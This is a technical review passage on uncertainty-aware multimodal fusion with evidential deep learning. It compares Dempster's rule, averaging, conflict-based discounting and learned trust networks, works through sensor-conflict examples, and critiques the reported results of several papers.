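| Dataset | Modalities | Dempster's rule | Cumulative fusion | Pairwise averaging | Averaging all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 2 | 52.4 | 53.5 | 50.8 | 49.3 |
| Caltech101 | 2 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 60.5 | 61.3 |
| HandWritten | 6 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 90.2 | 95.7 |
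| PIE | 3 | 91.4 | 90.8 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Scene15 | 3 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 56.2 |

These accuracies can't be compared with those in Xu and colleagues' tests, which altered only some of the cases. But averaging no longer has an advantage, even though Bezirganyan and colleagues tuned the training settings only for Xu and colleagues' method. On CUB and Caltech101, which have two modalities, accuracy is much lower than on normal cases under every rule. If both modalities are confident and one is wrong, none of these rules can identify the wrong one. With six modalities, the five correct ones can outweigh the replacement.

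Bezirganyan and colleagues conclude that the choice of rule has no statistically significant effect on accuracy. This seems right for most of the comparisons, but too strong for pairwise averaging. On conflicting inputs from HandWritten and PIE, pairwise averaging was 5.5 and 7.3 points less accurate than averaging all the modalities at once, with standard deviations of at most 2.7 points over ten runs. On normal inputs, the differences were only 0.3 and 1.3 points. A likely cause is that pairwise averaging gives the last modality half the total weight, which does little harm when the modalities agree but a great deal when the last one has been replaced. On Scene15, which has three modalities, the two methods performed about equally.

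Pairwise averaging is still in use. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Multi-View Trust Evaluation for Collaborator Selection via Evidential Deep Learning*, estimate how trustworthy a candidate device is from its past work for other devices, each of which counts as one view. In their two-view example, one opinion has a vacuity of 0.1 and the other 0.3, so the more certain opinion gets three times the weight, as intended. For more views, they apply the rule repeatedly. If ten devices had worked with the candidate, evidence from the last one in the sequence would have a weight of 1/2, and evidence from the first would have a weight of 1/512.

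## Discounting modalities that contradict the others

When the camera and the lidar confidently contradict each other, averaging leaves the fused vacuity at 0.1, while Dempster's rule and cumulative fusion lower it to 0.053. To raise the vacuity, a system can weaken the opinions before combining them. The standard operation for this is discounting, described in Shafer's 1976 book.

### Shafer's discounting

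As *Analysis and Extension of the Evidential Reasoning Algorithm* (2019) describes it, discounting multiplies every belief mass by a factor and moves the rest to the set of all classes, where it counts as ignorance. If η is the factor, a number from 0 to 1, the new opinion is

b′ = ηb

u′ = 1 − η + ηu

A discount factor of 1 leaves the opinion unchanged, and a factor of 0 turns it into complete ignorance. *Medical Image Segmentation with Belief Function Theory and Deep Learning* (2023) interprets the factor as the degree of belief that the source is reliable. If an engineer sets it to 0.8 for the lidar, the lidar's belief in "cyclist" falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and its vacuity rises from 0.1 to 0.28.

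Discounting shrinks all the belief masses in the same proportion, so the class with the most belief doesn't change. The evidence shrinks much more than the belief masses do. It equals K times belief divided by vacuity, so the lidar's 27 units become 3 × 0.72/0.28, or about 7.7. However much evidence the network originally produced, the discounted opinion cannot contain more than Kη/(1 − η) units, which is 12 here. Discounting therefore also limits the damage from a network that outputs far too much evidence.

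The formula does not specify how to set the factor. A fixed factor for each modality can be learned from labelled data, but it does not change when a usually reliable sensor fails on one case. Bezirganyan and colleagues instead calculate the factors for each case from the conflict between its modalities.

### Discounted belief fusion

Their method, discounted belief fusion, has five steps:

1. Calculate the degree of conflict for every pair of modalities and arrange the values in a matrix.
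2. Subtract each value from one, which gives an agreement matrix.
3. Multiply the values in each modality's row of the agreement matrix. The product is that modality's factor η.
4. Discount each opinion by its factor.
5. Average the evidence of all the discounted opinions at once.

At the crossing, the degree of conflict between the camera and the lidar is 0.729, so their agreement is 0.271. Each modality's agreement with itself is 1, so both discount factors are 1 × 0.271 = 0.271. Discounting lowers each sensor's main belief from 0.9 to 0.244, raises its vacuity to 0.756, and leaves it with slightly less than one of its 27 units of evidence. The average has a belief of 0.122 in each of "pedestrian" and "cyclist", with a vacuity of 0.756.

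The two classes are still tied, each with a probability of 0.374. With only two modalities, the conflict matrix is symmetric, so both modalities always get the same discount factor. Bezirganyan and colleagues justify this by noting that there is no way to tell from the evidence which of the two is reliable.

The degree of conflict suits this purpose because complete ignorance conflicts with nothing, a property that Martin also discusses in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* (2017). A lidar that detects nothing in fog therefore does not reduce the camera's belief. Dempster's measure is less suitable because it would discount two sensors that share an ambiguous opinion.

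Because step 3 multiplies the agreements, many small conflicts can add up to a large discount. If six modalities each have a conflict of only 0.1 with every other, each factor is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Bezirganyan and colleagues therefore add an exponent λ, which they credit to Martin's work:

agreement = (1 − conflict^λ)^(1/λ)

A larger λ makes the method more tolerant of conflict, especially weak conflict. The table shows the effect of λ on a small conflict and on the conflict at the crossing.

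| λ | Agreement at a conflict of 0.1 | Agreement at a conflict of 0.729 | Fused vacuity at the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.271 | 0.756 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.685 | 0.384 |
| 3 | 0.9997 | 0.849 | 0.236 |

With λ = 3, the factor for the six mildly conflicting modalities rises from 0.59 to 0.998. The method also avoids the paradox in Zadeh's example, where the fused vacuity is 0.99 with λ = 1 and 0.69 with λ = 3.

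Bezirganyan and colleagues suggest choosing λ using validation data or according to how strict the application needs to be. This makes it hard to interpret the discount factor as Shafer's degree of belief in a source. The same two readings give a factor of 0.271 or 0.849 depending on λ, and neither number is based on how often the camera has been right.

Expressing conflict as vacuity can also make it indistinguishable from weak evidence. After discounting, the fused opinion at the crossing is identical to the average opinion of two sensors that each had about one unit of evidence for a different class. A system that responds differently to weak evidence and to conflict should therefore keep the conflict matrix alongside the fused opinion.

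### Detecting swapped modalities

Bezirganyan and colleagues compared their method with the other rules on five datasets. They used the test described earlier, in which each altered case has one modality swapped for a reading from a different class. They averaged the results over ten runs and used λ = 1 throughout. The table gives the AUROC of the fused vacuity for detecting the altered cases.

| Dataset | Modalities | Dempster's rule | Cumulative fusion | Pairwise averaging | Averaging all at once | Discounted fusion |
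|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 2 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| HandWritten | 6 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| PIE | 3 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| CUB | 2 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Scene15 | 3 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Discounting improved results by a large margin on the first three datasets. On CUB, the improvement was about the size of the variation between runs, and on Scene15 there was no improvement.

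Bezirganyan and colleagues attribute these two results to each modality's vacuity. On Caltech101, both modalities have very low vacuity, so a swap produces a high degree of conflict. On Scene15, all three modalities are already uncertain on normal cases. On CUB, one modality is confident and the other is not. If one modality has a vacuity of 0.1 and the other 0.8, the degree of conflict is at most 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the discount is slight.

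The activation function matters for the same reason. Bezirganyan and colleagues used the exponential for their own method and softplus for the other rules, as the earlier papers had done. When they switched their method to softplus, its AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.68 on HandWritten and from 0.71 to 0.34 on PIE, which is no better than averaging. PIE has 68 classes, so a vacuity of 0.1 requires 612 units of evidence. That takes a raw score of about 6.4 with the exponential but about 612 with softplus. Averaging did not improve with the exponential, scoring 0.31 on PIE, so the improvement there required both the discount and an activation that can produce enough evidence.

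Discounting had little effect on accuracy. On the altered cases, the method was at most 1.4 points less accurate than the best other rule on any dataset. On Caltech101, its accuracy fell from 99.3 per cent on normal cases to 61.5 per cent on altered ones, because discounting both modalities equally does not help to identify the wrong one.

The accuracies also show that detecting conflict between modalities is not enough to tell whether a prediction is reliable. On Caltech101, altered cases were much more likely to produce an error, so their high vacuity was a useful warning. On HandWritten, accuracy was 97.6 per cent on both normal and altered cases, because five unaltered modalities could outweigh the sixth. The altered cases still tended to have higher vacuity, and a system that refused to classify them for that reason would mostly reject correct predictions.

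A six-sensor version of the crossing example shows how this happens. Suppose five sensors indicate a pedestrian and one indicates a cyclist, each with 27 units of evidence. The cyclist sensor conflicts with five others, so its discount factor is 0.271⁵, or about 0.0015, which removes almost all its evidence. But the other five each conflict with the cyclist sensor, so their factor is 0.271. The fused vacuity is 0.788, slightly higher than the 0.756 for one sensor against one, even though five against one is much stronger support for a pedestrian. The expected probabilities still favour the pedestrian, at 0.47 against 0.26 for each of the other classes.

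### When the majority is wrong

A sensor's factor depends only on how many other modalities it conflicts with and how strongly. In the earlier example with a radar, the camera correctly indicates a pedestrian, but the lidar and radar indicate a cyclist. The lidar and radar each conflict only with the camera, so each gets a factor of 0.271. The camera conflicts with both of them, so its factor is 0.271², or 0.073, and it loses the most belief even though it is correct.

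When the evidence is averaged, discounting raises the ratio of evidence for "cyclist" to evidence for "pedestrian" from two to about nine. It also sharply reduces the total evidence, so the probability of "cyclist" drops from 0.63 to 0.44 and the vacuity rises from 0.1 to 0.81. The vehicle still gets the wrong answer, but the high vacuity indicates that the answer is unreliable.

Counting conflicts this way is sensible if the sensors make unrelated errors, but much less so if a parked van blocks both the lidar and the radar. A larger λ would not protect the camera, because its factor is always the product of two agreements, while the others' factors contain only one. Protecting the camera requires information from outside the case, such as how often each sensor has been right in similar conditions.

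### An aggregation rule for sleep staging

In discounted fusion, conflict lowers confidence, but agreement does not raise it. If both sensors indicate a pedestrian, each with a vacuity of 0.1, the fused vacuity is also 0.1. In *A Conflict-aware Evidential Framework for Reliable Sleep Stage Classification*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted a rule that responds to both conflict and agreement.

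Their system divides a night's recording into 30-second epochs and classifies each as wakefulness, REM (rapid eye movement) sleep or one of three non-REM stages (N1, N2 and N3). It uses an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records brain activity, and an electrooculogram (EOG), which records eye movements. Eye movements help to identify REM sleep but do little to distinguish the non-REM stages from one another, so the system uses four evidential networks. Two networks, one with the EEG and one with both signals, distinguish all five stages. The other two, one with the EOG and one with both signals, distinguish only wakefulness, REM and non-REM. A mapping step then divides the non-REM evidence equally among N1, N2 and N3.

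To combine two opinions, Tian and colleagues first calculate a conflict score:

C = 1 − Σₖ bₖ⁽¹⁾bₖ⁽²⁾ / [(1 − u₁)(1 − u₂)]

The score is 0 when both opinions give all their belief to the same class, and 1 when they have no class in common. The fused opinion is then

u = C × 2u₁u₂/(u₁ + u₂) + (1 − C) × u₁u₂

b = [b₁u₂ + b₂u₁ + (1 − C)u₁u₂(b₁ + b₂)]/(u₁ + u₂)

At C = 1, this is the same as averaging the evidence. At C = 0, the fused vacuity is the product of the two vacuities, as it is under Dempster's rule when no beliefs contradict each other. Tian and colleagues illustrate the difference with two opinions that favour the same stage, with vacuities of 0.3 and 0.8. Their rule gives 0.24, whereas averaging gives 0.436, which makes the result less certain than the first opinion alone even though the second agrees with it.

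The table compares the fused vacuity under three rules, with λ = 1 for discounted fusion.

| Situation | Camera evidence | Lidar evidence | Averaging | Tian and colleagues | Discounted fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both indicate a pedestrian | 27, 0, 0 | 27, 0, 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Confident disagreement | 27, 0, 0 | 0, 27, 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Weak lidar return | 27, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
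| Both find it ambiguous | 13.5, 13.5, 0 | 13.5, 13.5, 0 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Only the lidar finds it ambiguous | 27, 0, 0 | 13.5, 13.5, 0 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.43 |

Tian and colleagues' rule separates agreement from conflict by lowering the vacuity when the sensors agree. When they confidently disagree, the vacuity stays at 0.1, as it does with averaging. Discounted fusion has a different weakness. In the last row, it removes more than a third of the camera's belief even though the lidar's reading is compatible with a pedestrian.

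Two propositions accompany the new rule, one that adding a consistent opinion lowers the vacuity and the other that adding a conflicting opinion with higher vacuity raises it. The proofs cover only the limits where C approaches 0 and 1. Tian and colleagues write that continuity or monotonicity arguments extend the results to values in between, but this is not true in general. If the original opinion has a vacuity of 0.1 and the new one 0.3, the fused vacuity exceeds 0.1 only when C is above about 0.58. At C = 0.5 it falls to 0.09. If the two vacuities are equal, as at the crossing, conflict cannot raise the fused vacuity above their shared value.

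The conflict score also mixes disagreement with ambiguity. Two identical opinions split equally between two classes have a score of 0.5. The sleep system's mapping step creates this kind of ambiguity. If the EEG network gives all its belief to N2 and the EOG network gives all its belief to non-REM, the two are compatible, but the mapping spreads the EOG belief over N1, N2 and N3, which makes the score 2/3. In non-REM sleep, five of the six pairs of networks include at least one mapped opinion, so the average score would be about 0.56 even if every network were confident and correct. In wakefulness and REM sleep, it could be zero.

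This may explain part of the pattern in Tian and colleagues' case study of one patient's night. Average conflict was low, sometimes zero, during continuous wakefulness or REM sleep, while 53 per cent of the 774 epochs scored between 0.3 and 0.6. About 43 per cent of the epochs scoring above 0.6 occurred at a transition between sleep stages, compared with 9 per cent of those with middling scores and 7 per cent of those with low ones. Transition epochs often contain features of both stages, and human experts also find them hard to label. Much of the strong conflict therefore came from overlap between the classes rather than from a faulty or mismatched signal.

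On four collections of sleep recordings, the full system's accuracy was between 85.3 and 88.9 per cent, which is 0.3 to 1.4 points above the best competitor on each. It was weaker on the N1 sleep stage, where on every collection at least one competitor had a higher F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms). Tian and colleagues also tested the fusion rule separately by replacing it with others in their system on one collection. Accuracy was 88.9 per cent with their rule, 88.4 with Xu and colleagues' rule and 87.4 with an average-based rule.

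They also tried the rule on four standard multi-view datasets. It had the highest accuracy on Scene15, CUB and PIE, but it led the next best method by 0.4 to 0.6 points, less than the variation between runs. To test its uncertainty estimates, they added noise to the inputs and found that vacuity rose. They did not replace one modality's input with one from another class, which would have shown whether the rule flags confident disagreement.

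With more than two opinions, the result depends on the order of combination. If the lidar and the radar both indicate a cyclist and the camera indicates a pedestrian, combining the lidar and the radar first gives a final belief of 0.90 in "cyclist" and a vacuity of 0.018. Combining the camera and the lidar first gives 0.71 and 0.055. Tian and colleagues acknowledge the problem and use a fixed order. They mistakenly claim that Dempster's rule has the same problem, but that rule gives the same result in any order.

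The system may also give too much weight to agreement. Its four opinions come from only two signals, and two of the networks receive the same pair. If all four opinions favour wakefulness with a vacuity of 0.1, the fused vacuity is 0.0001, as if four independent instruments had confirmed it.

### Conflict between altered copies of one input

These rules only compare finished opinions, so they cannot identify which of two confident sensors to distrust. Another approach is to test how stable each opinion is. *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou, 2026) does this for a single input. The method makes several altered copies of an image, with changes too small to affect its class, and runs an already trained evidential network on each. If the outputs disagree, it reduces the evidence.

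An earlier version of the paper, *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution* (2025), gives the details. The method calculates two scores from the Dirichlet parameters:

- Instability, C₁, measures how much the parameter for each class varies between copies. It is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over the classes.
- Contradiction, C₂, measures how far each copy supports several classes at once. For every pair of classes, the method calculates 2 × (smaller parameter/larger parameter) × (smaller parameter/S). It squares these values and adds them up, converts the sum x into 1 − exp(−βx), and averages the results over the copies. The setting β controls how sharply the score rises.

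The combined score is C = C₁ + C₂ − C₁C₂ − w(C₁ − C₂)², where w weights the penalty for a difference between the two. The method then averages the Dirichlet parameters over the copies and multiplies them by exp(−δC), where δ sets the strength of the reduction.

Suppose the camera network gives evidence of (27, 0, 0) for one copy and (0, 27, 0) for another. With β = 1, δ = 1 and w = 0, the instability is 0.62, the contradiction is close to zero and the combined score is 0.62. Discounting multiplies the parameters by 0.54, which raises the vacuity from 0.1 to 0.19.

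The paper states a theorem that C lies between 0 and 1 and, for w up to one half, never falls as either kind of conflict increases. The theorem requires the instability to be at most 1, which the formula does not guarantee. If there are five classes and five copies each produce very strong evidence for a different class, the instability is close to 2.

A more practical problem is that the method multiplies the Dirichlet parameters, including the "+ 1" that represents the prior. If no copy provides any evidence, every parameter is 1 and the contradiction score is 0.74 in a three-class problem. With the same settings as before, the vacuity becomes 2.09 and the belief masses become negative. This is harmless if a system only compares the total with a threshold, but a fusion rule needs a valid opinion. Multiplying the evidence instead, or using Shafer's discounting, would avoid this.

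The experiments measured coverage, the share of images that the system classifies instead of abstaining. Coverage should be high for familiar images and low for both unfamiliar images and images under adversarial attack, which makes small changes calculated to mislead the network. The table compares an ordinary evidential network with two versions of the method, one that only averages over the copies and one that also reduces the evidence.

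| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Method | Familiar, % | Unfamiliar, % | Attacked, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and clothing | Ordinary | 96.6 | 2.5 | 52.2 |
| | Averaging only | 94.9 | 2.0 | 16.4 |
| | Full method | 94.2 | 2.0 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | Ordinary | 67.3 | 10.9 | 20.0 |
| | Averaging only | 60.5 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| | Full method | 54.7 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| Flowers and weeds | Ordinary | 63.7 | 8.9 | 13.6 |
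| | Averaging only | 51.7 | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| | Full method | 47.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

On digits, averaging over the copies accounts for nearly all of the improvement under attack. The conflict score adds more on flowers, where it cuts the coverage of attacked images from 6.9 to 1.9 per cent. On CIFAR-10 and flowers, the full method abstains on an additional 13 to 16 per cent of all familiar images compared with the ordinary network. The paper calls this loss of coverage minimal, which is fair for digits but not for these two datasets.

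Because the methods abstain at different rates, coverage alone is not enough to judge how much better the new score ranks the images. Barker and colleagues' conference slides also give the score's AUROCs for the digits, which rose from 0.984 to 0.998 for separating familiar from unfamiliar images and from 0.966 to 0.983 for separating familiar from attacked images. These gains are smaller than one might expect from the fall in coverage from 52.2 to 15.5 per cent.

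Barker and colleagues report tests only on single images, not on several modalities. A designer could apply the method to each sensor before fusion. If the camera's output changed across altered copies of its input while the lidar's stayed the same, the system would have a reason to discount the camera more, which the conflict matrix for two modalities cannot provide. This might help with a noisy or attacked sensor, but probably not when the lidar has a clean view of a cyclist behind the pedestrian, because every altered copy of the lidar reading would still show a cyclist.

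## Learning how far to trust each modality

A system that counts disagreements discounts the outlying modality most heavily, even when that modality is the only one that is right. A system can instead learn from past mistakes. If labelled recordings include many cases in which the lidar network mistook a pedestrian for a cyclist in heavy rain, a second network can learn to recognise such readings and predict that the lidar network is probably wrong, whatever the camera indicates. The system can then discount the lidar before fusion and keep most of the camera's belief.

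*Navigating Conflicting Views* (Lu, Buntine and colleagues, 2025) builds this idea into evidential classifiers. Each modality has the usual evidential network that classifies the case and a trust network that predicts whether that classification is correct.

### The iceberg example

Lu and colleagues explain the method with three observers who judge whether the Titanic's route is safe. The captain and a polar bear consider it safe, but a dolphin, which can see the mass of ice below the surface, correctly considers it unsafe. The table gives their opinions, the trust assigned to each observer, and the opinions after discounting. The last row shows the result of combining the opinions with Dempster's rule.

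| Observer | Safe | Unsafe | Vacuity | Trust | Safe, discounted | Unsafe, discounted | Vacuity, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Dolphin | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Polar bear | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Fused | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.002 | | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.07 |

Without discounting, the two mistaken observers outvote the dolphin, and the fused opinion has almost no vacuity. (Lu and colleagues report 0.01, but their inputs give 0.002.) With discounting, "unsafe" receives most of the belief.

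Discounting by conflict would have made things worse. With λ = 1, Bezirganyan and colleagues' method gives discount factors of 0.26 for the captain, 0.33 for the polar bear and 0.11 for the dolphin, because the dolphin disagrees with both others. Equal trust would not help either, since "safe" would still lead by 0.57 to 0.32 if all three observers had a trust of 0.65. The correct answer comes out ahead only because the trust values differ in the right direction, and Lu and colleagues simply chose those values for this example.

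They also write that when observers conflict, the fused vacuity should be higher than any single observer's. Their own fused vacuity is not higher than the captain's original value of 0.10. The low value is still defensible if the trust values are right, because after discounting, only the dolphin has a strong opinion and little conflict remains.

### From a trust opinion to a discount

The trust network is itself a small evidential classifier with two classes, "trust" and "distrust". The degree of trust, p, is the network's expected probability for "trust", which equals the belief in "trust" plus half the vacuity. For the captain, the belief in "trust" is 0.6 and the vacuity is 0.1, so p is 0.65.

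The system then applies Shafer's discounting with p as the factor. Lu and colleagues show that this is the same as multiplying the evidence for every class by pu/(1 − p + pu), where u is the classifier's vacuity before discounting. Confident opinions therefore lose the largest share of their evidence. With a trust of 0.9, a camera network with 27 units of evidence keeps 12.8, while a network with a single unit keeps 0.87.

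The next table applies several trust values to the confident disagreement at the crossing, where the camera's evidence is (27, 0, 0) and the lidar's is (0, 27, 0). Dempster's rule combines the discounted opinions.

| Trust in camera | Trust in lidar | Belief in pedestrian | Belief in cyclist | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.053 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.448 | 0.448 | 0.105 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.757 | 0.066 | 0.178 |
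| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.379 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.575 |

A trust of 0.9 in the camera and 0.3 in the lidar breaks the tie, which conflict-based discounting can never do with two modalities. But if the object is really a cyclist, the same trust values produce the wrong answer with a vacuity of only 0.178. Conflict-based discounting would have left the classes tied and raised the vacuity to 0.756, which would at least warn the vehicle. Learned trust also gives little warning when it is high for both sensors, as in the second row.

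Like any expected probability, p does not distinguish a lack of evidence from evenly divided evidence. A reading unlike anything in the training data might therefore get a trust of 0.5 and keep half of its belief, even if the trust network's own vacuity is close to 1.

### Training the trust network

A trust network receives two inputs from its modality, the features and the belief masses that the classifier has assigned. Training has four stages:

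1. Train the trust networks alone. The target is "trust" if the classifier's prediction matches the label and "distrust" if it does not.
2. Train the classifiers, first on each modality's own loss and then on the loss of the fused opinion after discounting.
3. Hold the classifiers fixed and train the trust networks on the fused loss.
4. Repeat stage 2.

The loss in stage 1 is the expected cross-entropy without the KL penalty. Lu and colleagues apply label smoothing, which softens the targets from 1 and 0 to 0.95 and 0.05. This made little difference on Scene15, where accuracy stayed between 81.96 and 82.07 per cent for every amount of smoothing they tried, including none.

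Only stage 1 directly trains the trust networks to predict correctness, and it lasts one epoch in the reported experiments. In the published algorithm, it also comes before any training of the classifiers, so the trust networks learn from the mistakes of classifiers with random parameters. After stage 1, the trust networks are trained on the fused loss, which can be lowered by any trust values that improve the fused prediction, so a trust of 0.9 need not mean that the modality is right 90% of the time.

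Two propositions support the method. The first is that discounting gives the correct class the largest fused belief if at least one modality is right. Its proof assumes a trust near 1 for every correct modality and near 0 for every incorrect one, so it describes what an almost perfect trust network would achieve. The second is that discounting raises the fused vacuity of conflicting modalities. It does the same for agreeing modalities, because it lowers the evidence of each modality, and under Dempster's rule less evidence always means more vacuity.

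### Results on six datasets

Lu and colleagues trained on 80 per cent of each dataset, tested on the rest and averaged the results over ten runs. The table gives accuracies in per cent on ordinary test cases, without swapped modalities. The last two columns show results with an added pseudo modality, which joins the features of all the others.

| Dataset | Dempster's rule | Xu and colleagues' averaging | Learned trust | Dempster's rule, pseudo modality | Learned trust, pseudo modality |
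|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HandWritten | 99.63 | 99.57 | 99.68 | 99.75 | 99.98 |
| Caltech101 | 94.30 | 94.25 | 95.26 | 94.41 | 95.07 |
| PIE | 87.43 | 91.40 | 93.31 | 91.69 | 94.63 |
| Scene15 | 73.99 | 64.34 | 77.83 | 78.41 | 82.01 |
| HMDB | 73.30 | 72.90 | 74.35 | 74.01 | 75.55 |
| CUB | 92.50 | 92.58 | 93.33 | 93.67 | 94.08 |

Learned trust outperformed plain Dempster's rule on all six datasets, by 5.9 points on PIE, 3.8 on Scene15, and about one point or less on the other four. The modalities' own predictions also agreed more often on most datasets. Lu and colleagues attribute the increased agreement to training with the discount in place, because discounting a finished opinion cannot change which class has the most support.

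On Scene15, trust discounting contributed about one percentage point of accuracy, roughly a quarter of the total gain over the original Dempster method. The Dempster method reached 74.0 per cent. Lu and colleagues' training procedure reached 76.8 without the trust networks and 77.8 with them. With the pseudo modality, the corresponding figures were 78.4, 81.1 and 82.0.

A larger test used Food101, which pairs photographs of food with text and has about 61,000 training cases. Lu and colleagues trained the image and text encoders together with the evidential networks. Learned trust with a pseudo modality reached 93.1 per cent, against 92.5 for the same design without it.

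Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?*, later ran the pseudo-modality version on seven datasets and found it less accurate than plain Dempster's rule on five of them. On HandWritten it reached 96.7 per cent, compared with the 99.98 that Lu and colleagues report. On LandUse it reached 19.5 per cent, against 61.0 for Dempster's rule, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.9 points between runs. This large variation suggests that the staged training can fail on some datasets. Zhang and colleagues were testing a competing method and may not have tuned this one as carefully, but their results are a reason not to assume that the gains carry over to new data.

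### What learned trust requires

A trust network needs examples of its modality's mistakes, but an accurate classifier makes few. If the camera network is right on 99 per cent of 10,000 labelled cases, the trust network has only 100 errors to learn from, spread across different kinds of weather and object. Errors on the training set may also be unrepresentative, because a classifier can memorise training cases that it would otherwise get wrong. Errors on a separate labelled set would be more representative, but setting those cases aside would leave less data for training the classifiers.

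The errors seen in training must also resemble those that occur in use. A trust network trained on rain and darkness will not necessarily assign low trust to a camera with a cracked lens.

Unaligned modalities are even harder to handle. When the lidar has a clear view of a cyclist behind the pedestrian, its features resemble those of any correctly classified cyclist. Lu and colleagues' trust network takes only the lidar's features and beliefs as input, so it cannot detect that the camera is pointed at a different object. It can help only if mismatches correlate with something in the lidar data, for example if returns from that distance have often belonged to the wrong object.

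### Fixed trust and trust for each case

A simpler approach is to learn one trust value for each modality and use it for every case. Lu and colleagues note that the version of trust discounting they started from, by Jøsang and others, worked this way. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) used a fixed trust value for each combination of modality and class in medical image segmentation, the task of labelling each part of a scan. At the crossing, these values could reflect that the lidar network is dependable for cars but poor at recognising cyclists.

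Fixed values require much less data than a trust network, and an engineer can inspect them. But they average over conditions. Suppose the lidar network is right 95 per cent of the time in dry weather and 30 per cent of the time in heavy rain, and it rains heavily in a fifth of all cases. The overall rate is 82 per cent. A fixed trust of 0.82 is a little too low in dry weather and far too high in heavy rain, when discounting the lidar matters most.

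### Reliability weights on clinical data

Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*, learn a weight for each case without using correctness labels for it at all. Their system does not use Dirichlet distributions. Each modality's network instead estimates a set of 32 hidden features, with a mean μ and a variance for each. The inverse of the variance is the precision, τ, and a small additional network outputs a reliability weight r between 0 and 1. For each feature, the fused estimate is

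precision = 1 + Σ rτ

mean = Σ rτμ / precision

where the sums run over the available modalities and the 1 comes from a standard normal prior. A missing modality simply drops out of the sums.

Suppose a chest X-ray gives a feature a mean of 1 and an electrocardiogram gives it a mean of −1, both with a precision of 9. With weights of 0.9 and 0.3, the fused mean is 0.46 and the fused variance is 0.085. The variance would be the same if both modalities had given a mean of 1. Disagreement therefore does not directly affect the fused uncertainty, and only a lower weight can raise it.

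The weight r and the precision τ enter the formulas only as the product rτ, so a weight of 0.5 with a precision of 8 has the same effect as a weight of 0.8 with a precision of 5. Since training on the final prediction cannot separate these cases, Palo and colleagues conclude that r is not a calibrated probability of good quality.

They tested the system on two tasks with hospital data. The Symile-MIMIC task is to detect an enlarged heart from X-rays, electrocardiograms and laboratory values. The HAIM-MIMIC-MM task is to predict death within 48 hours from structured records, physiological time series, X-rays and text. The table gives the AUROC for each task, averaged over five runs. The "missing" columns average over every incomplete combination of modalities, and the "corrupted" columns average over tests with one degraded modality. Flex-MoE, a competing method, sends different combinations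 of available modalities through specialised subnetworks.

| Method | Symile, complete | Symile, missing | Symile, corrupted | HAIM, complete | HAIM, missing | HAIM, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fusion without weights | 0.721 | 0.668 | 0.722 | 0.850 | 0.749 | 0.837 |
| Flex-MoE | 0.757 | 0.693 | 0.750 | 0.869 | 0.783 | 0.859 |
| With reliability weights | 0.758 | 0.701 | 0.759 | 0.869 | 0.798 | 0.856 |

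The clearest advantage is on HAIM with missing modalities, but only part of it comes from the weights. Palo and colleagues trained their full system on incomplete inputs, but trained the version in the first row only on complete ones. In their ablations, training on incomplete inputs improved results substantially, and the weights improved them further on HAIM.

Corrupted inputs test a reliability weight more directly, and here the results are weaker. On HAIM, Flex-MoE did slightly better. On Symile, the average score was no lower with corrupted inputs than with clean ones, so most of the corruptions can't have removed much useful information. The weights responded to corruption differently depending on the modality, and Palo and colleagues report failure under severe degradation. As with the trust networks already described, the weights had not been trained on badly degraded inputs, since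 no system in the comparison had trained on these corruptions. Palo and colleagues call dependable quality signals an open challenge.

### Evidence in different units

Fusion can go wrong even when no sensor is faulty, if the networks produce evidence on different scales. Suppose the lidar network produces ten times as much evidence as before for the same readings. When the sensors disagree, the camera's evidence is still (27, 0, 0), but the lidar's is now (0, 270, 0). Averaging gives (13.5, 135, 0), so the probability of "cyclist" rises from 0.48 to 0.90 and the vacuity falls to 0.02, even though the object and the quality of the readings are unchanged.

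Zhang and colleagues argue that separately trained networks need not measure evidence on the same scale, because modalities differ in their features and noise, and the networks differ in design. In a small demonstration, they gave two networks the same input features and changed only the depth of one, and the two produced different amounts of evidence. They also found that, on the Caltech images, predictions with the same vacuity were not equally reliable across modalities.

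The training loss explains much of this. For an image of a pedestrian, evidence of (27, 0, 0) gives an expected cross-entropy of 0.07, and (270, 0, 0) lowers it to 0.007. If a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, more evidence keeps reducing the loss, and the final amount of evidence depends on when training stops, the activation function and any penalties. Mistakes limit the evidence, but the limit differs between networks because each makes different mistakes, and the separate losses have no term that compares evidence across modalities.

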